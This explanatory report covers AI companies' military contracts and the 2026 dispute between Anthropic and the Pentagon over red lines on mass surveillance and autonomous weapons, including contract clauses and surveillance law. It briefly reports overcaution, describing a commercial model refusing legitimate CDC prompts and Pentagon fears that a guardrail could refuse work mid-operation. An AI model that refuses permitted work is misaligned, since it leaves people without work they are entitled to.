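# AI companies, defence contracts and safety red lines: how public disputes shape corporate policy

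## How AI companies came to work for the military

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from enormous amounts of text. It can answer questions, write software and, when connected to other tools, carry out tasks with little supervision. A handful of American companies build the most capable models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). They sell to businesses and governments. Since 2024, Claude's users have included the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

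Much of the Pentagon's work with Claude is desk work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, also lists support for military operations and software engineering for offensive and defensive cyber operations.

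The companies attach conditions to these sales. A red line is a use that a company says it will not allow for any customer, and Anthropic has two. The first is mass domestic surveillance, the large-scale monitoring of people inside the United States, though its exact scope is disputed. The second is fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits in early 2026, the government tried to cut it off from all federal business. By then, Claude had been on classified military systems for more than a year.

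### How a model reaches a military user

An AI company can sign a contract with the Pentagon directly, let a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft run its model in data centres the government already trusts, or have a defence contractor build the model into the contractor's own software. The best-known example of such software is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir data platform that the military uses for targeting, among other things. It grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google left after its staff protested in 2018. These routes can overlap. Claude, for example, reached classified work inside Palantir's software, which ran on Amazon's cloud.

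Security rules explain why Anthropic worked through partners. A classified network is a computer system, cut off from the public internet, that only people with a security clearance may use. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified work, and level 6 covers information up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. Few companies hold level 6 accreditation, but Palantir and Amazon both did when Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership in November 2024, so Anthropic could in effect use theirs. Procurement rules are also a hurdle, and firms that have already mastered them have an advantage, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024).

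Meta did the same that autumn with its Llama models. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin and Snowflake. Another partner, Scale AI, retrained Llama to create Defense Llama, which can help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's weak points.

How a model reaches the military determines who has agreed to what. On a contractor's platform, the platform company agreed to Anthropic's conditions, and the soldier or analyst was the platform's customer. Anthropic also does not run the model once it is on the platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit, Anthropic's part in putting models on Pentagon systems is "limited to providing the model". Cloud firms and the Pentagon test each new version themselves, and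 Anthropic cannot see what military users type into it.

By mid-2025 the Pentagon was using AI models through several channels. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), listed an Army workspace built on software from Ask Sage and data platforms with embedded models, such as Advana and the Maven Smart System. In December 2025 the Pentagon added GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform that initially offered Google's Gemini and later included ChatGPT and Grok. More than 1.3 million personnel used it in its first five months, according to Pentagon figures that the broadcaster DW reported.

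### Usage policies, contract terms and laws

A usage policy is a company's published rules on what customers may do with its models. The company alone writes the policy and can change it. Anthropic's general policy forbids, among other things, designing weapons and watching people without their consent. Read literally, that would rule out much of what armies and spy agencies do, so Anthropic wrote a separate addendum for government customers. Anthropic says, for example, that the addendum allows analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the general policy does not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the version for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare remained throughout.

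A policy of this kind binds a customer only if the customer agrees to it in a contract. If either party breaks a term, the other can sue or end the contract, and the two can change the terms whenever both agree. The court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

Laws, by contrast, bind the government whichever company it buys from, and no vendor can loosen them. The Pentagon's internal rules rank below the laws, and the department can revise them itself. The most relevant here is Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which sets review and testing requirements but does not ban such weapons.

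An all-lawful-uses clause, also worded as "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes", is a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. A company that signs one without exceptions gives up its own limits and relies on the law's. This matters most where the law is silent or lawyers disagree about it, and both are common in surveillance. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* cites the bulk collection of phone records that Edward Snowden exposed. The government defended that programme by arguing that data about who called whom, and for how long, did not carry the same privacy protection as the calls themselves. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the magazine that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to work out what illegal surveillance of Americans means.

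The same red line can therefore restrict customers more or less, depending on where the company has written it down. Google and OpenAI both say they share Anthropic's red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Critics reply that these commitments rest on contract language that is not legally binding, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Judging who is right requires reading the contract clauses, because a spokesperson's statement about shared values does not settle what a customer may do.

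### Anthropic's way onto classified networks

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with AI safety as its stated purpose. The company moved into national security work deliberately and fairly early. By its own account, it began collecting the necessary approvals and partners in 2023, and in the summer of 2024 it put some Claude models on GovCloud, Amazon's service for US government customers.

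Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon followed in November 2024 and placed the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform, in an environment accredited at level 6. Anthropic and Palantir said the models would sift large volumes of data, spot patterns, review documents and help officials decide quickly in urgent situations, and that officials would still make the decisions. The announcement did not mention weapons, but a tool that finds patterns in intelligence can also help find targets, and the general wording did not rule this out.

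*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), published on 6 June, introduced Anthropic's models built for agencies working in classified environments and said that agencies were already using them. The Pentagon had had access since March, through Anthropic's partner platforms. Anthropic built Claude Gov on feedback from those agencies, to handle classified material better, work in more of the languages they needed and analyse cybersecurity data. It also refuses less often than an ordinary commercial model, which may decline a request about, say, a threat assessment because the same request from a member of the public would look dangerous. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when the commercial Claude refused some of its prompts.

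After an 18-month review, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon also authorised Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified cloud work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic's two restrictions were in force when the Pentagon granted both approvals.

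Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company (one building the most capable models) on the government's classified networks. Scientific American says much the same of Claude, with the caution "by public accounts". However, Microsoft's cloud services built on OpenAI's models won approval for the highest classification level some months before June 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), whereas the Palantir environment went only as far as secret. That approval doesn't prove that anyone used the services. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) still described Google, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026 as not yet in use on classified systems, and credited Anthropic's lead to Palantir. Anthropic's lead therefore seems real, but it is less certain that the company was first.

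### The prototype agreements of July 2025

Anthropic had no direct agreement with the CDAO until the summer of 2025. OpenAI got one in June, and on 14 July the office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each of the four companies' agreements had a ceiling of $200 million.

The legal form was a prototype "other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this as a flexible but legally binding way to pay for research and prototypes without all the regulations that govern ordinary defence contracts. Each company had nearly the same broad official task, which was to develop prototype AI capabilities for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" is the Pentagon's term for its administrative side). The CDAO said it wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model takes a series of steps towards a goal rather than just answering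 one question.

The companies described their plans differently. Anthropic promised to work out with the Pentagon where AI would help most, to build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's own data, and to help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. OpenAI stressed health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchases, and cyber defence. It added that every use had to comply with its usage policies. In mid-2025, OpenAI could still announce a Pentagon deal on its own terms, and Anthropic's restrictions also remained in place.

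News coverage called these $200 million contracts, as in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). That figure was the ceiling, the most the government may spend under each agreement. The amount it has formally committed, called the "obligation", was far smaller. U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists obligations of $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company that appears where one would expect xAI and is presumably the entity through which xAI signed. The department had committed the same sum to OpenAI in June. The four obligations total about $8 million, compared with combined ceilings of $800 million.

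The gap did not close quickly. The contract database HigherGov listed $2.0 million in obligations under OpenAI's agreement at the end of March 2026, although the Pentagon had by then extended the agreement's possible end date to June 2027. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in a single round in February 2026, so losing a $2 million pilot could not by itself have done the company much harm.

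Accounts differ on how far Anthropic's pilot had progressed, though they could both be true at different dates. Anthropic describes a scoping period in which the two sides worked out where Claude might be useful and the Pentagon judged it the best option for some proposals. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that the Pentagon was already using Claude under the pilot to analyse imagery and other intelligence, separately from the work through Palantir.

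The civilian side of government also made a deal for Claude. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, announced that all three branches of government would be offered Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025).

### Anthropic and the Trump administration before 2026

During these dealings, Anthropic and the Trump administration were quarrelling in public. In January 2025 Amodei called Stargate, an AI investment project that Trump had promoted, "chaotic", and objected when Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. That spring Anthropic lobbied against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, which Amodei called "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times article in June. The company opposed an AI agreement with Gulf states, and in September Amodei criticised the administration's approach to export limits on advanced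 chips. Anthropic had also hired several former Biden officials, which David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, took as a sign of its loyalties. The Wall Street Journal reported that people close to Sacks looked into whether Claude was a "woke AI", meaning one with a left-wing slant. In July Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". By September the two sides were also at odds over Anthropic's usage policy, because it restricted surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration service. In October Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened the public to get rules that suited it. Amodei published a rebuttal, and in December he met officials and senators to try to repair relations. Anthropic still publicly supported the administration's AI Action Plan, and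 the Pentagon signed its prototype agreement with the company in the same month as the "woke AI" order. But that autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage policy with an all-lawful-uses clause.

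## How the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon escalated

The talks about GenAI.mil soon spread beyond it. According to Anthropic, by the end of 2025 the Pentagon wanted the company to drop its usage policy for every current and future deployment of Claude, and had sent draft contract language to that effect. Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. They exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later called their tone "consistently respectful". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In public, the disagreement escalated into a government-wide ban within seven weeks.

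### The January instruction

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a six-page strategy by Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, on how the military should adopt AI. Most of it concerns speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Near the end he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave the acquisition office 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

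Hegseth's order of 9 January limited what the Pentagon's own negotiators could concede. Before it, Michael could have granted Anthropic an exception in a single contract. Afterwards, an exception would have contradicted a written order from his superior, and Google, OpenAI and xAI could have asked for the same. Hegseth could have limited the order to new contracts or let officials waive it case by case. The same memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive other internal requirements. The order's 180-day period ran until 8 July, so the order itself did not require a settlement in February.

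Three days later, Hegseth said in a speech on military AI, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) describes this as a veiled reference to Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hegseth also promised that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke" and announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil.

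Amodei answered privately on 15 January with a long email to Michael proposing guardrails. He wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and were not a comment on how the Pentagon conducts operations. Anthropic could instead have stayed off GenAI.mil, or accepted the Pentagon's clause there and fought only for its limits on classified work. Its three competitors had already agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails on unclassified systems. But the Pentagon wanted one rule for every deployment, so it might not have accepted different terms for classified and unclassified work. Amodei also made his case publicly in an essay that month, calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments.

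### The Maduro operation

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel did. Claude's part in the raid became public in mid-February. Two sources told Axios that the military had used the model during the operation itself, not only to prepare for it, though Axios could not establish what for (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Albergotti reports that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid through Palantir's software, but argues that it played no meaningful role in the capture.

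The quarrel is about a conversation between Anthropic and Palantir after the Maduro raid. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude, "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove". The Palantir executive was alarmed and told the Pentagon, according to the official quoted in Fox News' *Maduro raid questions trigger Pentagon review*. Albergotti reports that the exchange took place during a regular check-in between the two companies. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* relays a milder account from the Wall Street Journal, in which an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had deployed the model.

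Anthropic called the official account false. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

These accounts may describe the same conversation. Anthropic's denial does not rule out a technical question about the raid, and the Pentagon's version depends on what one Palantir executive inferred from how the question was asked. The court found nothing in the government's record showing whether the Anthropic executive had doubted Claude's abilities, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop Claude's use. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection before the Pentagon took any action against the company.

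*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's own account, which he gave on a podcast in March. When he heard about the question to Palantir, he wondered what would happen if the software went down, or a guardrail caused a refusal, in "the next fight like this one". He told Hegseth about this worry, and it became "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" because the Pentagon had no other supplier.

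That was a reasonable worry, whatever Anthropic had asked. The direct remedy is a second supplier, and Michael later approached OpenAI and brought in xAI. An all-lawful-uses clause would not help in an outage, and it prevents refusals only if the company also changes how the model behaves. The Pentagon could also have asked Amodei in January what his executive had meant. Anthropic could have put any question about a raid directly to the Pentagon in writing, since Palantir had its own contracts to protect and good reason to report a doubtful remark.

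The Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" in the autumn, months before the raid, so the raid did not start the dispute. It gave officials a concrete story about why a supplier's limits might be dangerous.

### The leaks

News stories citing unnamed people had covered the negotiations since January. In their emails, both Michael and Amodei complained about the "noise", and Amodei objected to public remarks by "senior administration officials". In mid-February, the leaks began to include threats.

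On 13 February an official told Axios that the Pentagon would re-evaluate the partnership. Two days later the Pentagon's position was that "everything's on the table", including a complete break, though a senior official still spoke of an "orderly replacement". On 16 February Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that Hegseth was "close" to designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier. A senior Pentagon official said that untangling Claude from military systems would be painful, and added, "we are going to make sure they pay a price". Anthropic says that no official had raised a supply-chain concern with it before this threat.

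Cancelling Anthropic's contract would have been simpler, but it was a weak threat against a company whose annual revenue Axios put at $14 billion. A designation could also affect Anthropic's sales to other customers, because military contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their own work. Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest US companies were its customers.

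A source told Axios that senior defence officials had long been annoyed with Anthropic and welcomed the chance to "pick a public fight". The Pentagon was also negotiating with three of Anthropic's competitors over classified work, and Hegseth was using the dispute to show them that he would "play hardball", according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). One official claimed that one of the three had already accepted "all lawful purposes", but a person familiar with the talks said much remained undecided.

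Both sides argued their case in the press. Anthropic's spokespeople answered officials' threats of punishment with a stock line about "productive conversations, in good faith", but Amodei had also given the New York Times an interview on 12 February about AI in surveillance and weapons. On 19 February Breaking Defense reported an interview in which Michael said it was "not democratic" for Anthropic to limit military use of Claude, but also called the company one of America's "national champions". He later accused Anthropic of using the talks for its own public relations.

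The Pentagon could have acted more quietly by telling Anthropic privately that it would not renew the contract, starting to prepare another model for classified networks, and accepting the company's offer to help with the change. The obstacle was time, because other companies' models were, as a senior official conceded, "just behind" for specialised government work.

### The ultimatum of 24 February

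Hegseth summoned Amodei to the Pentagon on Tuesday 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also attended. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth brought his deputy, the head of acquisition, his chief spokesman, the department's top lawyer and Michael. One official described the meeting as "not warm and fuzzy at all", but another source called it cordial. The person quoted in PBS News' *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* also called it cordial and said that Amodei did not budge on his two limits.

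Heck later told the court that Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but had said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. According to Heck, Hegseth also brought up the Palantir conversation, and Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised any concern about the raid. Hegseth did not say that the models were unsafe or open to tampering. The government did not dispute Heck's account.

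Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February (5:01, according to an official who spoke to the press) to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. The government had used that law during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior official told Axios that the aim this time was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards. A defence consultant thought Anthropic could fight this in court by arguing that the law covers commercially available products and the government's Claude was custom-built.

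After the meeting, an official told reporters that Hegseth would both invoke the Defense Production Act and designate Anthropic a security risk. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. They are hard to reconcile as formal findings, but both follow from the Pentagon's dependence on Claude, which had alarmed Michael in January. The Act would have let the Pentagon keep using Claude without Anthropic's limits, while the designation would have ended that use and punished the company. Making both threats also showed Anthropic how badly the Pentagon wanted Claude. One official had told Axios before the meeting that "the only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them."

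Hegseth could have set the same deadline privately, or waited until closer to 8 July, when other models might have been ready for classified work. The two sides could also have signed a partial agreement covering everything they had settled and left the two disputed uses for later.

Anthropic had some room to compromise on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei accepted that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but objected that today's models are not reliable enough. A restriction that lapsed once a model passed agreed tests would have fitted that position. He offered joint research to make the systems more reliable, which he says the Pentagon did not accept. Surveillance was harder to bargain over because his objection did not depend on how well the models performed. He opposed practices the law already permits, such as buying records of Americans' movements without a warrant.

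### Refusal and ban

The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. Anthropic said the new language "made virtually no progress" on the two limits but that the company was not walking away from the talks, according to PBS News' *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says* (2026). On 26 February Amodei published his refusal, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He wrote that the Pentagon had the right to choose its contractors. He promised a smooth move to another provider if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, and said Claude would be available during the transition "for as long as required", on the terms Anthropic had proposed.

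Officials had already told the press about the ultimatum, and staff, customers and competitors were waiting for an answer. He could have emailed his refusal to Michael and let the deadline pass. Publishing it instead gave everyone an answer, but also made it much harder for Anthropic to soften either limit later.

President Trump acted before the deadline, posting on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February that "EVERY Federal Agency" must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during it. Hegseth posted on X at 5:14 p.m., minutes after the deadline. He ordered the designation, wrote that the decision was final, and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic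 said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published the same day, that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted it directly about the status of the talks.

Other agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its platform for federal agencies, the government's personnel office blocked access, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. Meanwhile OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and the Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude in strikes on Iran hours after the president's order.

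None of these agencies was a party to the dispute over military contract terms. Trump could have confined his order to the Pentagon or let Friday's deadline pass, and Hegseth could have just ended the July 2025 agreement. Hegseth instead announced a designation under Section 3252 before taking the steps that law requires, which are to consult the relevant officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would do, and then notify Congress.

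### The determination and the last emails

On 2 March Michael approved a four-page memorandum arguing that Anthropic was a "hostile party" that could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. On 3 March Hegseth made the formal determination and wrote to the congressional committees.

Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", adding that he was running out of time. At 8:48 that evening, Anthropic received Hegseth's notice of the designation, dated the day before. The two-page notice, issued under Section 3252, repeated the statute's wording without specifying the risk and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal. A second letter designated the company under a broader law, the 2018 supply-chain act.

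Also on 4 March, The Information published a memo that it said Amodei had sent to staff on 27 February. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". The court found no sign that officials knew of the memo when Hegseth made his determination on 3 March, so it did not cause the designation, but it probably made the talks harder.

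On 5 March (6 March in some accounts), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days, by early September. The order also covered defence contractors' contracts with the department. Trump told Politico that he had fired Anthropic "like dogs". The Slop's *Anthropic called Pentagon's bluff* reports that Michael posted on 6 March that no negotiation was active, and that he ruled out new talks a week later. It is the only source in this report for how the talks ended. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

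Within two days, Michael both described Anthropic as an unacceptable security threat and told its chief executive that a deal was close. The court's explanation was that the government was negotiating a contract with the company while publicly punishing it. The court thought officials might well have "quietly made a deal with Anthropic" once they had made an example of it. Government lawyers argued instead that the Pentagon would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused in silence, and that the Pentagon's willingness to keep talking showed the company's public statements were not the issue. Michael's memorandum makes that argument difficult to accept, because he wrote that the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable" business negotiation partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

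Even on 3 March, Hegseth could have delayed the notice for a few days while the lawyers finished the draft. Anthropic could also have accepted Michael's text that morning, if the remaining differences were as small as he suggested.

### What going public did to the bargaining

Several offers were open when the deadline arrived. Anthropic was willing to accept every lawful use except two, work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and support a change of supplier at nominal cost. At a meeting on 4 December, it had also raised the possibility of exceptions to its own limits. Michael said the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception, and he later described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. On the Pentagon's side, Hegseth had said on 24 February that the department would "love" to work with the company, and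 Michael was still sending drafts a week later.

An orderly separation would have given both sides most of what they said they wanted. The Pentagon would have had a supplier that accepted its terms, and Anthropic would have kept its limits. But the Pentagon would not have had an immediate replacement for Claude, and the separation would not have served as a warning to other suppliers.

The public deadline made it harder for either side to compromise. Michael said on the podcast that he wanted to give all the AI companies "the same exact terms", so a visible concession to Anthropic would in effect have been a concession to all four. If the Pentagon had let Friday pass without acting, the other three would have seen that its threats were empty. If Anthropic had given way after a public threat, its government customers would have learned that threats work, and according to Axios some of its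 engineers were already uneasy about working with the Pentagon.

A settlement became even harder to reach after 27 February, because Trump had written that the government "will not do business with them again" and Hegseth had called his decision final. Even if both sides' lawyers had approved Michael's draft of 4 March, someone would have had to persuade the president to reverse himself in public.

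Publicity may only have hastened a break that was coming anyway. Months of private talks had not resolved the disagreement, and a rule of "any lawful use" in every contract is incompatible with two exceptions to it. The main evidence against this view is Michael's "very close" email, but negotiators who want a signature often sound hopeful. Publicity did, however, make the break more costly for Anthropic. If the two sides had parted quietly, the company would have lost its small pilot agreement and its military work through Palantir. Anthropic estimated that the designation and the restrictions announced with it put several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk.

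## What the contract clauses permit and forbid

On the evening of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two red lines as OpenAI's own and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The two companies' principles are almost the same, but their contract terms differ. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic asked for explicit bans that would hold even where the government considered a use legal, while OpenAI accepted an all-lawful-uses clause. How much OpenAI conceded therefore depends on what the law allows and what the contract's other terms exclude.

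### What "lawful" leaves open on surveillance

American agencies can buy personal information that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Phone apps and websites record where people go and what they read, and data brokers sell the records to anyone who pays. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, says that an agency that buys enough of this data and analyses it with AI may in effect be carrying out mass surveillance, and that no current law prohibits this.

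The Pentagon has bought such data for years. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a 2021 New York Times report that the Defense Intelligence Agency had tracked Americans' movements without a warrant by buying their GPS coordinates. The agency's lawyers had approved the practice. According to Laperruque's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026), US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one user in a hundred was American, the command bought location data on nearly a million Americans.

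The legal basis for these purchases is uncertain. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that electronic location tracking required a warrant. The executive branch has never publicly explained why it thinks the purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Laperruque notes that no independent court has ruled on the question. The purchases are "lawful" in the sense that government lawyers approve them and no judge has stopped them.

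Agencies also pick up Americans' data while spying on foreigners. They rely on Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering, and on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), one section of which allows some collection without individual warrants. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, gives the example of an agency that taps an undersea cable to find al-Qaeda's messages. The tap may also gather messages from millions of Americans, and the agency can keep them and later search them for a particular person. The government calls this collection "incidental", although the agency knows in advance that it will happen.

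The government's terminology makes these practices hard to recognise. It has long held that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already has. In 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added, "Not wittingly." Months later, Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that the NSA routinely collected such data.

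Until recently, the main protection against mass analysis of such data was the amount of work it took. No agency had enough staff to read every text message sent in a month, and a search for a dissident's name would miss messages that did not use it. A language model could read every message for meaning and, in Astral Codex Ten's example, give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. In Astral Codex Ten's view, this would mostly be legal today for data bought from companies, except for some phone-location records.

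When a defence contract permits "all lawful purposes", the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret. In 2001 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote memos approving dragnet surveillance of Americans. Officials treated the memos as the law for years before the department withdrew them as unsound.

### What "lawful" leaves open on autonomous weapons

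Congress regulates the use of force in general, but Astral Codex Ten reports no known statute specifically on autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon did not explain "appropriate levels" in the original 2012 directive or in the 2023 version. The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term that can vary by weapon and situation. A commander who switches on a weapon for one hour in one valley may have exercised appropriate judgment without choosing any of its targets.

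Most of the directive is about procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development can begin. One of them is the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei. A similar panel must approve the weapon again before troops receive it. Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it operates only within the time and area its commander intended.

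Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are also exempt, provided they target objects and not people. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones or any system that is not a weapon. Software that only recommends targets probably falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon.

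The directive also binds only the Pentagon. The CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, is exempt, according to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 orders an update, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. Seven weeks later, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

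### Anthropic's two limits

The exact wording of the limits in Anthropic's contracts is not public. The fullest description comes from Amodei's statement of 26 February. He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He objects to the government buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, because AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In the talks, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to collect Americans' public information in bulk, including location, browsing and financial data from brokers. The Pentagon refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026).

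Anthropic's surveillance limit therefore depends on how many people an agency watches and where they are, not on whether the law allows it. An analyst could use Claude to investigate one suspected spy in Ohio. It is unclear where "mass" surveillance begins, and thezvi notes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the phrase has no standard meaning in American law. The newsletter, which relies partly on private sources, also reports that late in the talks Anthropic offered to allow work under FISA if Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. If that is right, Anthropic was prepared to have Claude work on collections that include some Americans' messages, but not to have it analyse bought data in bulk.

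The weapons limit covers only weapons that, in Amodei's words, take humans "out of the loop entirely". He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. Under this limit, Claude may study satellite images, find a missile launcher, rank it above other targets and suggest which weapon to use, but a person must then decide whether to attack.

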